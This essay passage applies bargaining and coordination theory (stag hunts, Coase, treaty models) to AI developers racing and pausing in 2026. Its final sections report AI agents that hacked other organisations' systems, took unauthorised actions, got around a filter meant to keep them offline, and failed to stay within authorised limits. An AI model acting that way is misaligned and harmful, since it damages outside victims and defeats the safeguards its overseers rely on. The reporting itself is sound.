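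But the treaty prevented far more building than it diverted. The United States alone gave up eleven unfinished capital ships totalling more than 450,000 tons, more than all 35 cruisers combined. Between the signing of the treaty and its expiry at the end of 1936, the three largest navies started only two battleships, both British and both allowed by the treaty. The treaty also did not cause all the cruiser building, since Britain would have needed cruisers to protect its merchant ships anyway. Cruisers could patrol trade routes and scout for a fleet, but they could not replace battleships in a major battle. They were therefore a poor substitute, and in the contest model a limit saves the most when the substitute is poor.

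### When several groups have to change together

The airlines and navies each faced rivals of their own kind. In other cases, a group cannot change because its members and those of a different group depend on each other. Yudkowsky gives the example of Craigslist, a website for classified advertisements, which buyers and sellers each use because the other group does. A better website would start with no users, so the first person to switch would have nobody to trade with. He calls this a two-factor market, and uses "multi-factor markets" for systems with more groups. His "factors" are groups of people, such as buyers and sellers, rather than the things on which rivals compete.

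His main example is scientific publishing. Many scientists say that replications, which repeat earlier studies to check their results, are important. Yet the most prestigious journals prefer new discoveries, and universities hire researchers who have published in those journals. Each group has a reason not to change first:

- An author who spends two years on a replication and publishes it in a minor journal is less likely to get a job.
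- A university that gives such papers full credit ends up appointing people whom other universities consider less distinguished.
- A journal that requires a replication with each new discovery loses the most striking papers to journals that do not, and other researchers cite it less.

Suppose most authors would switch to a journal that publishes replications if most universities gave them credit for it, and most universities would give credit once most good authors had switched. If a campaign persuades 40 per cent of authors, the universities still won't give credit, and those authors soon have reason to switch back. A campaign that persuades 60 per cent can work only if those authors keep publishing in the new journal until the universities have changed their hiring. This differs from an ordinary stag hunt, where people who move together are rewarded at once, because the authors have to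 wait for another group to reward them.

Change is easier to start with a small group that others will follow. Yudkowsky mentions a few cases in which the whole editorial board of an overpriced journal resigned and founded a new one, and researchers in the field began submitting their papers there instead. Editors are few enough to talk to each other, and authors know and trust them. He expects changing scientific standards to be much harder than leaving a publisher, because the case for it is less obvious and people disagree more about what to do.

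Yudkowsky's account is a dialogue between invented characters, and he does not measure how many authors, editors or universities would prefer a different system. Some people have reason to like the present one, because a researcher with several papers in a prestigious journal would lose if those papers counted for less, and publishers earn money from those papers. Scientific publishing may survive partly because influential people do not dislike it, whereas the dialogue explains how a system could survive even if everybody disliked it.

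### What AI developers compete on

AI developers likewise depend on several groups, including investors, customers, staff, suppliers of computing power and governments. The stock market listing of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, shows the scale of some of these pressures. The listing had raised about $81 billion when trading began on 19 November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. No company had initially raised as much by going public, though the rocket and AI company SpaceX ended up with $85.7 billion from its June listing after using an option to sell extra shares. Private share sales to companies including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia were to bring Anthropic another $26 billion, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026).

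When one AI developer raises capital, its rivals come under pressure to raise capital too. In October, OpenAI, Anthropic's closest rival, was hurrying to secure commitments from investors before Anthropic's listing, according to Reuters sources cited in The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026).

Investors also base their decisions on what they expect other investors to do. Yudkowsky describes start-ups that need several rounds of funding, where early investors back only companies that they expect later investors to back. An opinion that few investors hold can then decide who gets money, because each investor thinks the others hold it. By the same logic, a developer that slowed down could lose investors who approved of its decision but expected others to sell. However, raising a large sum can make slowing down easier, because a company with $107 billion of new money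 can survive a bad year.

Customers have been willing to pay Anthropic, but they have alternatives. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $17 billion, up 47 per cent from the previous quarter, according to Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge* (2026). OpenAI has cut the prices of its cheaper models and told investors that it might cut them again. Some investors doubt that Anthropic can keep growing so fast while competitors offer cheaper open-source tools, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype*.

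The same article puts Anthropic's commitments for computing power and data centres at about $900 billion, roughly thirteen times its annual revenue at the third-quarter rate. Unless the payments stretch over many years, the company can meet them only if its revenue keeps growing or investors keep providing money. It also has to plan for computing power well before it knows how many customers it will have. A company that expects to slow down should therefore commit to less, but then it may not have enough computing power if its rivals carry on.

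Researchers can take their skills to a competitor or start one. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to start one in 2021 because they feared that OpenAI was not developing AI safely. The listing was expected to make thousands of current and former Anthropic employees millionaires on paper, which gives them a personal stake in the company's growth. But pay is not the only thing that matters to researchers. Jacob Coxon, who quit his research job at Anthropic in September over the risks of AI, spoke at a protest outside its headquarters on the day of the listing.

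Governments also compete with each other. Successive US administrations have restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, treating computing power as a matter of national standing. A government may worry that slowing its own developers would give up a lead to another country, whatever it thinks of the risks.

A reputation for safety is the factor most likely to reward restraint. Anthropic has built its identity on safety, and critics attack it on the same ground. An open letter in the week of the listing accused it of a reckless attempt to amass power. But customers and investors cannot easily observe how safe a developer's unreleased systems are, so a convincing promise may earn much the same reputation as a costly precaution. OpenAI's leaders have argued that without common safety guidelines, a more cautious company would lose to competitors who ignored the risks, according to UA.News'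 *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). If they are right, a cautious developer gains less from its reputation than it loses in customers and capital.

Whether a limit on AI development would shift competition to other inputs depends on how easily developers can replace one input with another. Large training runs, skilled researchers and small experiments are partly complements, since a better method is of little use without the computing power to apply it. They are also partly substitutes, because a better method can produce the same capability with less computing power. When Anthropic delayed a large training run in November, smaller research continued, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, expected that research to make up some but not all of the lost time. This suggests that small experiments can only partly replace large training runs.

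A law could limit the computing power that developers use to make AI more capable, or it could forbid them to train and release models above a certain capability without adequate safeguards. UA.News reports that Amodei prefers the second approach. A limit on capability would remove much of the benefit of switching from one input to another, because it would apply to the result. Developers could still compete on price, sales and how quickly they release models below the limit. They might compete harder on these, since trailing competitors could catch up while the leader waited at the limit. As in the contest between unequal players, the leader would have the most to lose by accepting the limit.

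## Why is a shared alternative costly to negotiate?

A leading developer that would lose by accepting a limit might still accept it if its rivals paid it enough. The economist Ronald Coase made the general case for such bargains in 1960. For example, a factory's smoke might do $100,000 of damage a year to its neighbours and cost the factory $60,000 to stop. If the neighbours have a legal right to clean air, the factory stops because that is cheaper than compensating them. If the factory has a legal right to pollute, the neighbours can pay it $80,000 to stop, and both sides are better off. The smoke ends in either case, and the law affects only who pays.

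According to the Coase theorem, if bargaining cost nothing, no group would go on for long with something that all its members wanted to stop. Coase suggested that the costs of bargaining could prevent a deal. Some textbooks therefore claim only that people will reach an agreement whenever it is worth more than it costs to negotiate. On that view, if a harm persists, ending it must be worth less than the negotiation would cost. *Costly Coasian Contracts* (Anderlini and Felli, 1997) argues that this is plainly wrong about how businesses behave, and that even a modest cost can block a valuable agreement, depending on who has to pay it and when.

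### Paying before the talks begin

Negotiators spend a good deal before they meet on studying the law in each country, researching the other side, and looking for wording precise enough to cover what might happen later. AI developers discussing a cap on research computing, for example, would first have to settle what counts as research.

In Anderlini and Felli's basic model, talks take place only if both sides have paid such a cost. Suppose an agreement is worth 100 in total, bargaining power would give the first side 20 and the second side 80, and each must spend 30 to prepare. The total cost is 60, so the agreement would leave a profit of 40. But the first side would spend 30 to get 20, so it stays away and no talks take place.

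The second side could offer to share its gains. A payment of 15 would leave the first side with a profit of 5 and the second with 35. But preparing to negotiate this payment also costs money, say 2 each. The first side cannot recover its 2 once it has spent it, so it will then accept any payment that covers the 10 it still stands to lose. The second side knows this and would offer barely more than 10. That would leave the first side about 2 worse off than if it had never started negotiating, so it doesn't start. The two sides could negotiate over who pays the 2, but that would have its own costs, and Anderlini and Felli show that adding further rounds of this kind does not help.

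Within the model, the deal would still go through if the first side threatened to refuse any payment below 12 and the second side believed it. Anderlini and Felli set this possibility aside because, once the 2 has been spent, both sides would be better off ignoring the threat.

An even split does not guarantee an agreement either. If each side gets 50, each makes a profit of 20 when both prepare, but a side that prepares alone loses 30. This is a stag hunt, and with these payoffs a side should prepare only if it is more than 60 per cent sure that the other will prepare too. The doubt disappears if one side prepares first and the other can see that it has.

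The result also depends on both sides having to prepare. If the second side could do the work for both, it would spend 30 and still keep 50. Or it could publicly promise, before anyone had spent anything, to pay 15 to a partner that came to negotiate. Anderlini and Felli accept that an agreement covering everything in advance would solve the problem if negotiating it cost nothing, but they doubt that this is the case.

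Often the parties do meet, but prepare too little. A side that will get a fifth of the benefits stops preparing when another dollar spent on preparation would still add five dollars to the agreement's total value, because it would receive only one of them. The agreement is then vaguer than would be best for the two sides together.

### Not knowing what the other side would accept

Each side usually knows only what an agreement is worth to itself, and has reason to misstate it. A factory that could stop cheaply will claim that stopping is expensive, and neighbours who suffer badly from the smoke will claim that they hardly mind it.

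Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no clever set of bargaining rules can fully solve this. They consider a seller and a buyer who each know their own value for an object but not the other's. The object can be a right to carry on polluting. The two values are independent, each can fall anywhere in a certain range, and the ranges overlap, so neither side can be sure that a deal is worthwhile. No rules can then meet all of these conditions at once:

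1. Neither side can gain by misrepresenting its value.
2. Neither side expects to lose by taking part.
3. No outsider contributes money.
4. The object changes hands whenever the buyer values it more than the seller does, and only then.

The first condition is less restrictive than it looks, because rules that reward honesty can achieve any outcome that bargainers can reach by bluffing. If people bluff under some set of rules, a mediator could instead ask for their true values in confidence, work out how they would have bluffed, and carry out the result.

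In Myerson and Satterthwaite's main example, applied to the factory, the cost of stopping and the town's benefit are each equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and $1 million. If both sides knew both figures, they would agree to end the smoke in half of all cases, and the average gain, counting the other half as zero, would be about $167,000. Rules that made honesty each side's best choice and let every worthwhile deal go ahead would have to give each side that whole gain on average. Since the deal produces the gain only once, an outsider would have to add another $167,000 on average.

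Without a subsidy, the best possible rules achieve an average combined gain of 9/64 of $1 million, or about $141,000. Under one set of rules that achieves this, each side writes down a price, and if the town offers at least as much as the factory asks, the price is set halfway between the two. The factory does best to ask for two-thirds of its true cost plus $250,000, and the town to offer two-thirds of its benefit plus about $83,000. A factory with a cost of $500,000 therefore asks for about $583,000, and a town with a benefit of $700,000 offers $550,000. The offer is too low, so the smoke continues, although any price between $500,000 and $700,000 would have left both better off.

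Under these rules, the two sides agree only if the town's benefit exceeds the factory's cost by at least $250,000. About 44 per cent of the worthwhile deals fail, but these are the least valuable ones, so the two sides lose only 16 per cent of the possible gain. The example is somewhat reassuring about very harmful practices, since deals with large gains usually succeed. It also shows a bias towards leaving things as they are. McKelvey and Page (2000), in *Status Quo Bias in Bargaining*, find the same bias in a wider class of cases, where people trade varying amounts instead of a single object.

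The theorem does not apply if everyone knows that a deal is worthwhile. If both sides had known that stopping costs at most $500,000 and is worth at least $600,000, they could have settled on $550,000. So if two rivals each know that the other wants a joint stop, they may still be able to agree on one without knowing exactly how much the other would gain.

Negotiation can fail even when everyone knows that a change would be worthwhile overall. *Decentralization, Externalities, and Efficiency* (Klibanoff and Morduch, 1994) considers an electricity company in Ohio that could replace an old power plant with a cleaner one, which would reduce acid rain in New York. New York can pay the company to build it, but the company might have built it anyway. Suppose the new plant is worth $100 million to New York, which knows only that the company's own net gain is equally likely to be anywhere from a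 loss of $100 million to a profit of $100 million. The company's loss cannot exceed New York's benefit, so everyone knows the plant is worthwhile overall. Offering $20 million raises the chance that the company builds from 50 to 60 per cent, which is worth $10 million to New York. But New York pays whenever the company builds, including when it would have built anyway, so the offer costs $12 million on average. Every other offer also loses money, so New York offers nothing.

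If New York's benefit were $200 million, its best offer would be $50 million, and the chance of a new plant would rise to 75 per cent. Klibanoff and Morduch conclude that voluntary bargaining works worst for small harms, contrary to a common assumption that these are easier to leave to the parties themselves. Their result depends on the company's right to refuse and its private knowledge of its costs. If either were missing, a suitable tax or bargain could bring about the best outcome.

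### Holding out for better terms

In the earlier example, plan A gave one actor 3 a year and the other 2, plan B did the reverse, and each got 1 without an agreement. An actor that accepts its less favoured plan immediately gains 1 a year over having no agreement. If it holds out and the other gives in, it gains 2 a year.

Fearon argues in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998) that nearly every attempt at cooperation between states begins with bargaining over terms, because there are many ways to write a treaty and states rank them differently. They face the problem of cheating only after they settle the terms. Fearon models bargaining and cheating as two stages of the same problem, whereas many scholars had treated them as separate kinds of problem and asked which kind a given issue belonged to. In his model, patient states are less tempted to cheat, as in the repeated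 prisoner's dilemma, but they have more reason to hold out for better terms because they will live with the agreement for longer.

The payoffs above show the conflict. Suppose an actor that cheats gets 4 for a year, after which the agreement collapses permanently. The actor with the worse terms will keep its promise only if its discount factor is at least two-thirds, meaning that it values a payoff next year at least two-thirds as much as the same payoff now. But before they agree, both actors may hold out for better terms. In the standard model of such a contest, called a war of attrition, neither knows when the other will give in, and the average wait is longer when they are more patient.

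| Discount factor | Does the actor with worse terms keep its promise? | Average wait for an agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | No | None worth waiting for |
| 0.7 | Yes | 1.4 years |
| 0.8 | Yes | 2.2 years |
| 0.9 | Yes | 4.7 years |
| 0.95 | Yes | 9.7 years |

In this model, the actors lose as much by holding out as they hoped to gain, so on average each does no better than if it had accepted its less favoured plan on the first day. Other outcomes are possible, such as one actor giving in at once because both expect it to. Fearon suggests that the tension between bargaining and enforcement explains the early Cold War arms race better than the fear of cheating alone.

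Holding out also favours those who mind the harm least. *Bargaining with Incomplete Information* finds that bargainers who lose a lot from delay are at a disadvantage, and that those who expect to gain more settle earlier. An actor that badly wants to stop may therefore have to accept worse terms. Waiting can show that a bargainer is not desperate, so delay is hard to avoid when neither side knows the other's position. Developers who back rival proposals for slowing AI could each have a reason to wait, even if they all preferred any of the proposals to none.

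A shorter agreement lowers the stakes of the negotiation, since the side that gets worse terms can reopen them in a few years. But each side then has less to lose by cheating near the end, so the parties have to accept weaker enforcement to start sooner.

### When everyone has to agree

Agreement is harder to reach with more parties when each of them can veto it. Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, study a proposal that needs everyone's consent, where each person privately knows how much they would gain or lose. If these gains and losses are independent of each other, the chance that the group approves the proposal falls towards zero as the group grows, even when approval is the better choice. In one of their examples, this happens although everyone knows that approval is better.

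If each of ten parties is equally likely to gain 3 or lose 1 from a joint stop, stopping is worthwhile overall about 95 per cent of the time, but the chance that all ten gain is only one in 1,024. In almost every case, the winners would therefore have to compensate the losers. A winner who pretends to be a loser receives money instead of paying it, and loses out only if the lie makes the agreement fail. That risk is serious when there are two parties, but in a group of a hundred, one more claim for compensation will hardly ever make the difference, so nearly everybody makes one and almost nobody is left to pay.

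Large numbers help in an ordinary market. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* cites a series of results showing that trade comes close to the ideal when there are many buyers and sellers. A seller who asks too much loses the buyer to another seller. When everyone has to consent, no party can be replaced, so each can ask for too much without being dropped from the deal.

The number of parties can make agreement difficult even when negotiating is free and nobody has secrets. *Transaction Costs can Encourage Coasean Bargaining* (Robson, 2012) discusses a known exception to the Coase theorem for three parties. If any two of them can make a profitable deal without the third, the one left out can always offer one of the others slightly more, so no deal is final. A cost of changing partners can then help by making the first deal last.

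### When people can stay out

A group can avoid the veto by letting those who want an agreement go ahead without the rest, but then each member would prefer to stay out. Avinash Dixit and Mancur Olson examined this problem in *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?* (2000). In their model, people first decide separately whether to attend a meeting. Those who attend can bargain perfectly and at no cost, and those who stay home benefit from whatever the others achieve.

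Suppose ending a nuisance is worth 10 to each member of a group and costs 15 in total, so any two members could pay for it. In a group of two, both come to the meeting because each knows that nothing will happen otherwise. In a group of three, if all follow the same strategy, each comes with a probability of one half, and the nuisance ends half the time. The chance that it ends falls to 28 per cent with six members and to about 19 per cent in very large groups. When the nuisance continues, it is because too few people came, even though everybody wants it to end and the meeting itself works perfectly. A group could avoid this by settling on two members who always come, but every member would prefer that the two were others.

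In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), the economist Scott Barrett asked how many countries would sign an environmental treaty if each could leave whenever it liked. He found that such a treaty tends to attract many members only when it achieves little more than the countries would have achieved separately.

A simple version with ten identical countries shows how severe this can be. Each unit of pollution cut is worth 1 to every country, and cutting *q* units costs a country *q*²/2. A country acting alone cuts 1 unit, and a member of a group of *k* countries cuts *k* units. If all ten cooperated, each would have a payoff of 50, compared with 9.5 if none did. But at most three will stay in a treaty, because a fourth member could leave, cut 1 unit instead of 4, and still benefit from the other three's cuts. The three members then get 11.5 each and the seven outsiders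 15.5, so the ten countries together get about 12 per cent of the possible gain from full cooperation.

In *Cooperation in the Unbalanced Commons*, Parson and Zeckhauser (1995) get a much more hopeful result from a model of ten countries of unequal size, based on the largest carbon emitters of the 1980s. The countries consider joining in order of size, and all members cut emissions by the same percentage. Groups of two, four and nine countries are stable, and the group of nine gets nearly all the benefit that a group of ten would.

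The two models differ mainly in what a member expects to happen if it leaves. In Barrett's model, it expects the others to stay. In Parson and Zeckhauser's, a member of the group of nine expects others to follow it until only four countries remain, so it would lose more than it gained by leaving. If it expected the other eight to stay, it would leave, and if the remaining members reasoned the same way, the group would shrink to the two largest countries. A treaty that lapses when too many members leave can encourage countries to stay, provided they believe the others would let it lapse.

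### Unequal interests and rival ideas of fairness

Inequality helped in that example by giving the countries an obvious order in which to join, but it makes agreeing on the terms harder. Parson and Zeckhauser point out that identical countries would quickly settle on equal cuts, because equal cuts would be fair by every reasonable standard and no country could claim to be a special case.

Real countries have many such claims. When Parson and Zeckhauser wrote, carbon emissions per person differed between countries by a factor of more than 100. In a 10 per cent cut, removing the last ton would have cost a few dollars in some European countries and several hundred in others. Equal percentage cuts favour countries that pollute heavily and can cut cheaply, while equal emissions per person favour populous ones. Japan could ask for lenient treatment because it already used energy efficiently, and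 Canada because it is large and cold. Negotiators tend to prefer, often sincerely, the principle that suits their own country.

A simple principle makes negotiation much easier because the parties have to agree on only one number instead of one for each country. It also discourages them from reopening the deal, because any exception is obvious. A compromise between two principles loses this advantage. For example, if three countries agreed to make cuts in the ratio 1 to 1.32 to 1.73, each would be tempted to argue over the decimals.

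This may be why most of the environmental agreements that Parson and Zeckhauser examined used equal percentage cuts, even though such cuts can be wasteful and unfair. They knew of only one recent negotiation conducted through unstructured haggling, which concerned a European directive on emissions from large combustion plants. The negotiators met twice a week for five years. Parson and Zeckhauser expected simple rules to work less well when the stakes are high, because countries that would accept a slightly unfair burden may refuse a very large one.

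### Can the parties make agreement cheaper?

Some of these obstacles have partial remedies, such as side payments, which can bring in a party that would otherwise lose. In Parson and Zeckhauser's model of one large and one small country, the small country may be better off with no agreement than with the agreement that is best for the two together, so the large country would have to compensate it. Compensation need not be money. For example, negotiators of the 1987 Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer wrote an exception that seemed general but had four conditions that only one Soviet plant could meet.

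But payments also reward exaggeration. A government that expects compensation will overstate its losses, and one that expects to pay may claim to be a victim too. A third party with money of its own can help. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* mentions a result that such help makes fully efficient trade possible when the expected gains are large. But a third party with no stake in the outcome is hard to find when a harm affects the whole world.

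Parties can also link issues. Suppose one agreement would leave country A worse off by 1 and country B better off by 3, and another would do the reverse. Each country would veto the agreement that hurts it, but both would gain 2 from adopting the two together. Parson and Zeckhauser leave linked issues out of their model but note that countries have more to trade when they value several issues differently. But each side also has more to hide. Figueroa and Skreta (2026), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi-Asset Bilateral Trading*, extend Myerson and Satterthwaite's problem from one asset to two, and each side's private information then has three parts instead of one.

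Starting with a small group reduces the number of vetoes and conversations. The founders can then change the terms to attract others, or adopt stronger measures as more join. But they may not dare to start without an important rival. In the climate talks that ended in Rio de Janeiro in 1992, countries led by the European Community wanted binding limits on emissions. They accepted a much weaker treaty so that the United States would sign, although they could have made a stricter agreement among themselves.

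Fixed terms can replace haggling. In the example of the factory and the town, neither side has any reason to lie if the price is fixed at $500,000 and each can only accept or refuse it. This achieves 75 per cent of the possible gain, compared with 84 per cent under the best possible rules. However, somebody still has to choose the price, and both sides will try to influence that choice.

More recently, some people have hoped that AI tools will make negotiation much easier. Software agents could draft terms, search for deals that cover many issues, and bargain for people who would never find the time to meet. This would help most with the cost of preparation. If an AI system cut that cost from 30 to 19 for each side, the side with a share of 20 in Anderlini and Felli's problem would negotiate.

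An AI mediator would help less with private information. Myerson and Satterthwaite's limit holds "no matter what the rules of their bargaining game might be", and it already allows for a perfect mediator who hears both sides in confidence and charges nothing. An AI mediator that relies only on what the parties tell it cannot do better. One that could inspect their records, and reveal only whether a deal was possible, might do better because neither side could hide its true position. But rivals would have to trust it with their secrets, and they might not agree on who should build it.

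*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which people wrote instructions for AI agents, which then negotiated with each other well over 100,000 times. Warm agents reached agreement more often but got less from their deals, while dominant agents got more. The stakes were invented, but the results suggest that AI agents will not remove the temptation to hold out. Someone who cares mainly about the terms has reason to send a tough agent, and if everybody does so, fewer will reach agreement.

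## What does an actor lose by stopping when the others do not?

An actor that tires of negotiating can stop the harmful behaviour on its own and hope that the others follow. If they don't, it has given up part of its competitive position for nothing. Whether this is worth trying depends on how large that loss would be and how likely the others are to follow.

Suppose an actor would end up 10 better off than now if everyone stopped, but 30 worse off if it stopped and any of the others carried on. If *p* is the chance that all the others stop, stopping is worth 10*p* − 30(1 − *p*) on average, which is positive only when *p* is above 0.75. An actor that stands to gain *G* and lose *L* should stop only if *p* is above *L* / (*G* + *L*). Larger stakes do not by themselves lower this threshold, since an actor with 100 to gain and 300 to lose also needs a chance above 75 per cent.

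With one other actor, stopping is worthwhile only if the chance that the other will also stop is at least 75 per cent. With nine others who decide independently, each must be about 97 per cent likely to stop, because 0.97 to the power of nine is about 0.76. If each is only 90 per cent likely to stop, the chance that all nine do is 39 per cent, and an actor that stops loses 14.5 on average.

Game theorists use the same calculation to compare the two equilibria of a stag hunt. The risk-dominant equilibrium is the one an actor would aim for if it thought the other was equally likely to stop or carry on. The payoff-dominant equilibrium is the one that gives both actors more. With 10 to gain and 30 to lose, the joint stop is payoff dominant, but carrying on is risk dominant because an even chance that the other will stop falls short of the 75 per cent needed. The same is true of Skyrms's hunters,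 who also needed to be three-quarters sure. In the milder stag hunt at the start, the threshold was exactly one half, so neither equilibrium was risk dominant. A joint stop is both payoff dominant and risk dominant only if an actor would lose less from failure than it would gain from success.

### When the others talk to each other

The figure of 97 per cent assumes that each of the nine others decides independently. Actors who talk to each other don't, because the same promise or rumour reaches all of them, and each is more likely to stop if it expects the rest to. Suppose a round of talks has an 85 per cent chance of going well. If it goes well, each of the nine has a 99 per cent chance of stopping, and if it goes badly, nobody stops. Overall, each is then only about 84 per cent likely to stop, but the chance that all nine do is about 78 per cent, which is enough.

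Independence is an especially poor assumption when a few people make the decisions. In *An easy coordination problem?*, Grace (2026) questions the common view that coordinating not to build more dangerous AI is incredibly hard. She points out that four of the people apparently caught in the race say that AI poses a huge and imminent risk. If a stop depended on those four alone, each would need to be about 91 per cent sure of each of the other three, even if they never spoke. Governments and foreign developers would add to the number of parties whose decisions matter.

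A stop may also succeed if some actors do not join it. In the table, the gain is still 10 and the loss 30, and the nine others are again assumed to decide independently.

| Others who must stop, out of nine | How likely each must be to stop |
|---|---|
| 9 | 97% |
| 8 | 89% |
| 7 | 80% |
| 5 | 61% |

Allowing two absentees therefore makes a large difference, but a stop with absentees may achieve less. If it is worth only 5 to those who join, an actor has to be 86 per cent sure of success instead of 75. Some actors may also prefer to be absent, like the members of the earlier groups who hoped someone else would attend the meeting.

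When a stop can succeed without every actor, shared rumours can make it less likely to succeed. Suppose at least seven of nine actors must stop, and each is 90 per cent likely to do so. If they decide independently, the chance that enough of them stop is about 95 per cent. If they all follow the same rumour, so that either all stop or none does, the chance is 90 per cent.

### Why "rabbit" is the default

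People rarely know these probabilities, so they go by what they think others will do. A Schelling choice is the option that people pick without conferring because each expects the others to pick it. Raymond Arnold's *The Schelling Choice is “Rabbit”, not “Stag”* (2019), an online post, argues that the Schelling choice in modern Western society is usually the safe option. Arnold writes that he has often made the mistake of changing his own behaviour because a problem would go away if everybody changed theirs, and found months later that hardly anyone had joined him.

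His main example, taken from Duncan Sabien, has five hunters who share whatever they catch. Hunting stag costs each hunter 5 and brings in 50 in total if all five take part. Hunting rabbit costs a hunter 1 and brings in 3. If all hunt stag, each gains 5, and if all hunt rabbit, each gains 2. If one hunts rabbit while the rest hunt stag, the stag escapes, and the stag hunters lose 4.4 each while the rabbit hunter loses 0.4.

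Compared with hunting rabbit, a hunter does 5.4 better by choosing stag if all the others do, and 4.6 worse if any of them does not. On these payoffs alone, a hunter needs to be only 46 per cent sure that the other four will all choose stag. But Alexis has reserves of 15 and can easily withstand a failed hunt, while Elliott has 5 and would be left with 0.6, less than he needs to hunt a rabbit. If Elliott counts this as a further loss of 10, he has to be 73 per cent sure of the others. Alexis may think him timid, but he faces a greater danger. Alexis could solve this by giving Elliott 1, or all five could hunt rabbit once more to build up their reserves.

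Arnold argues that anyone who wants to organise a stag hunt has to build common knowledge first. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* gives the example of students who each know that their instructor will be late but can't be sure that the others know until one of them says so in front of the rest. A polite nod at a meeting does not create common knowledge, because one person may think that everybody has promised ten hours of work while another thinks that they have promised one.

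Arnold expects a project to fail when people lack common knowledge, unless a few of them do far more than their share. Extra effort can help when one person's work can replace another's, but nobody can follow a new norm on someone else's behalf. An AI developer could do more than its share of safety research and publish the results, but it cannot slow down in a rival's place.

Arnold also thinks it unfair to accuse people who hunt rabbit of defecting. A tenant who promises to pay the rent and doesn't is defecting, but a person who never agreed to a project is not. His policy is to keep about 30 per cent of his resources in reserve and choose actions that are worthwhile on their own and also show that others can trust him. Occasionally he asks who would commit to something larger, and goes ahead if enough people commit.

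His evidence is his own experience of an office and a small community, and the advice partly fulfils itself, because people who expect others to hunt rabbit will hunt rabbit too. A reply to the post objects that the right default depends on the particular hunt. It goes through some fifteen questions, from which one can draw the main conditions under which a joint hunt fails:

- Failure costs a lot compared with what success would bring, or some member cannot survive a single failure.
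- One absentee ruins the hunt, and no smaller group could succeed.
- Some members do not know about the plan, or do not know that the others know.
- Some members think the result would be bad even if the plan worked.
- Members who promise to take part often don't.
- The attempt itself does damage, for example by cutting people off from their friends.

The reply's author had tried to get his friends to leave Facebook, and counted eleven of fourteen problems as still unsolved. He left anyway, because he disliked Facebook so much that he lost little by being elsewhere alone. He explained his reasons publicly and praised those who followed. In the calculation above, reducing the loss from 30 to 2 lowers the threshold from 75 per cent to 17 per cent. The author adds that a hunt rarely needs everybody who might come, only the people the others rely on.

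### AI developers that held back in 2026

Anthropic once promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, whatever its competitors did. It dropped that promise in February 2026, in a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

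Under the change, Anthropic would lose at most its lead by stopping alone. A developer two months ahead could delay for about two months under such a rule. But if every developer adopted the rule, only the leader would ever pause, and if they were tied, none would.

In October, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June. He thought it had probably lost a significant part of a several-month lead as a result, according to *Same Song, New Ticker* (2026), a newsletter article critical of the company. This is the clearest admission of a loss in any of these cases, but it is the company's own estimate, made after the event. The company also held back only the model's release, so training could continue.

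In August, OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training after their AI agents broke into other organisations' computers. OpenAI had found that its agents were probably behind a July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it was preparing for release. It kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Six days later, it began releasing its new flagship, GPT-6 Astra.

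Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. Two incidents prompted the pause, including one in which its model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions. Axios reported in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) that the company also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and that product teams stopped developing new features. Each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before returning to its old work. But Axios stressed that Anthropic was not stopping altogether.

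OpenAI announced a broader pause in September. An agent in a training run had got around a filter meant to keep it off the internet and had questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It also said it would pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and all use of them that involved tools. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to summer incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI set no end date, saying it would resume training once it was confident in its additional safeguards.

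OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI gave up whatever the new model would have earned that autumn but could still sell GPT-6 Astra. There is no published estimate of the lost sales.

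On 30 November, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of building a model. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic wanted better protection against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) and better alignment, meaning closer agreement between the model's behaviour and what its developers intend.

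According to UA.News, Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from making models more capable to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 other employees. It could extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. It also adopted a rule not to use each new frontier model for research on making later models more capable during the 14 days after training it.

### How much did the pauses cost?

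Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a passage that StanislavKrym (2026) reproduces in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. He argued that the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If Anthropic led its nearest rival by three months and paused for six weeks while that rival kept going, it would lose about half of its lead. If it led by one month, it would end up about two weeks behind. It would keep most of an eight-month lead over Chinese developers.

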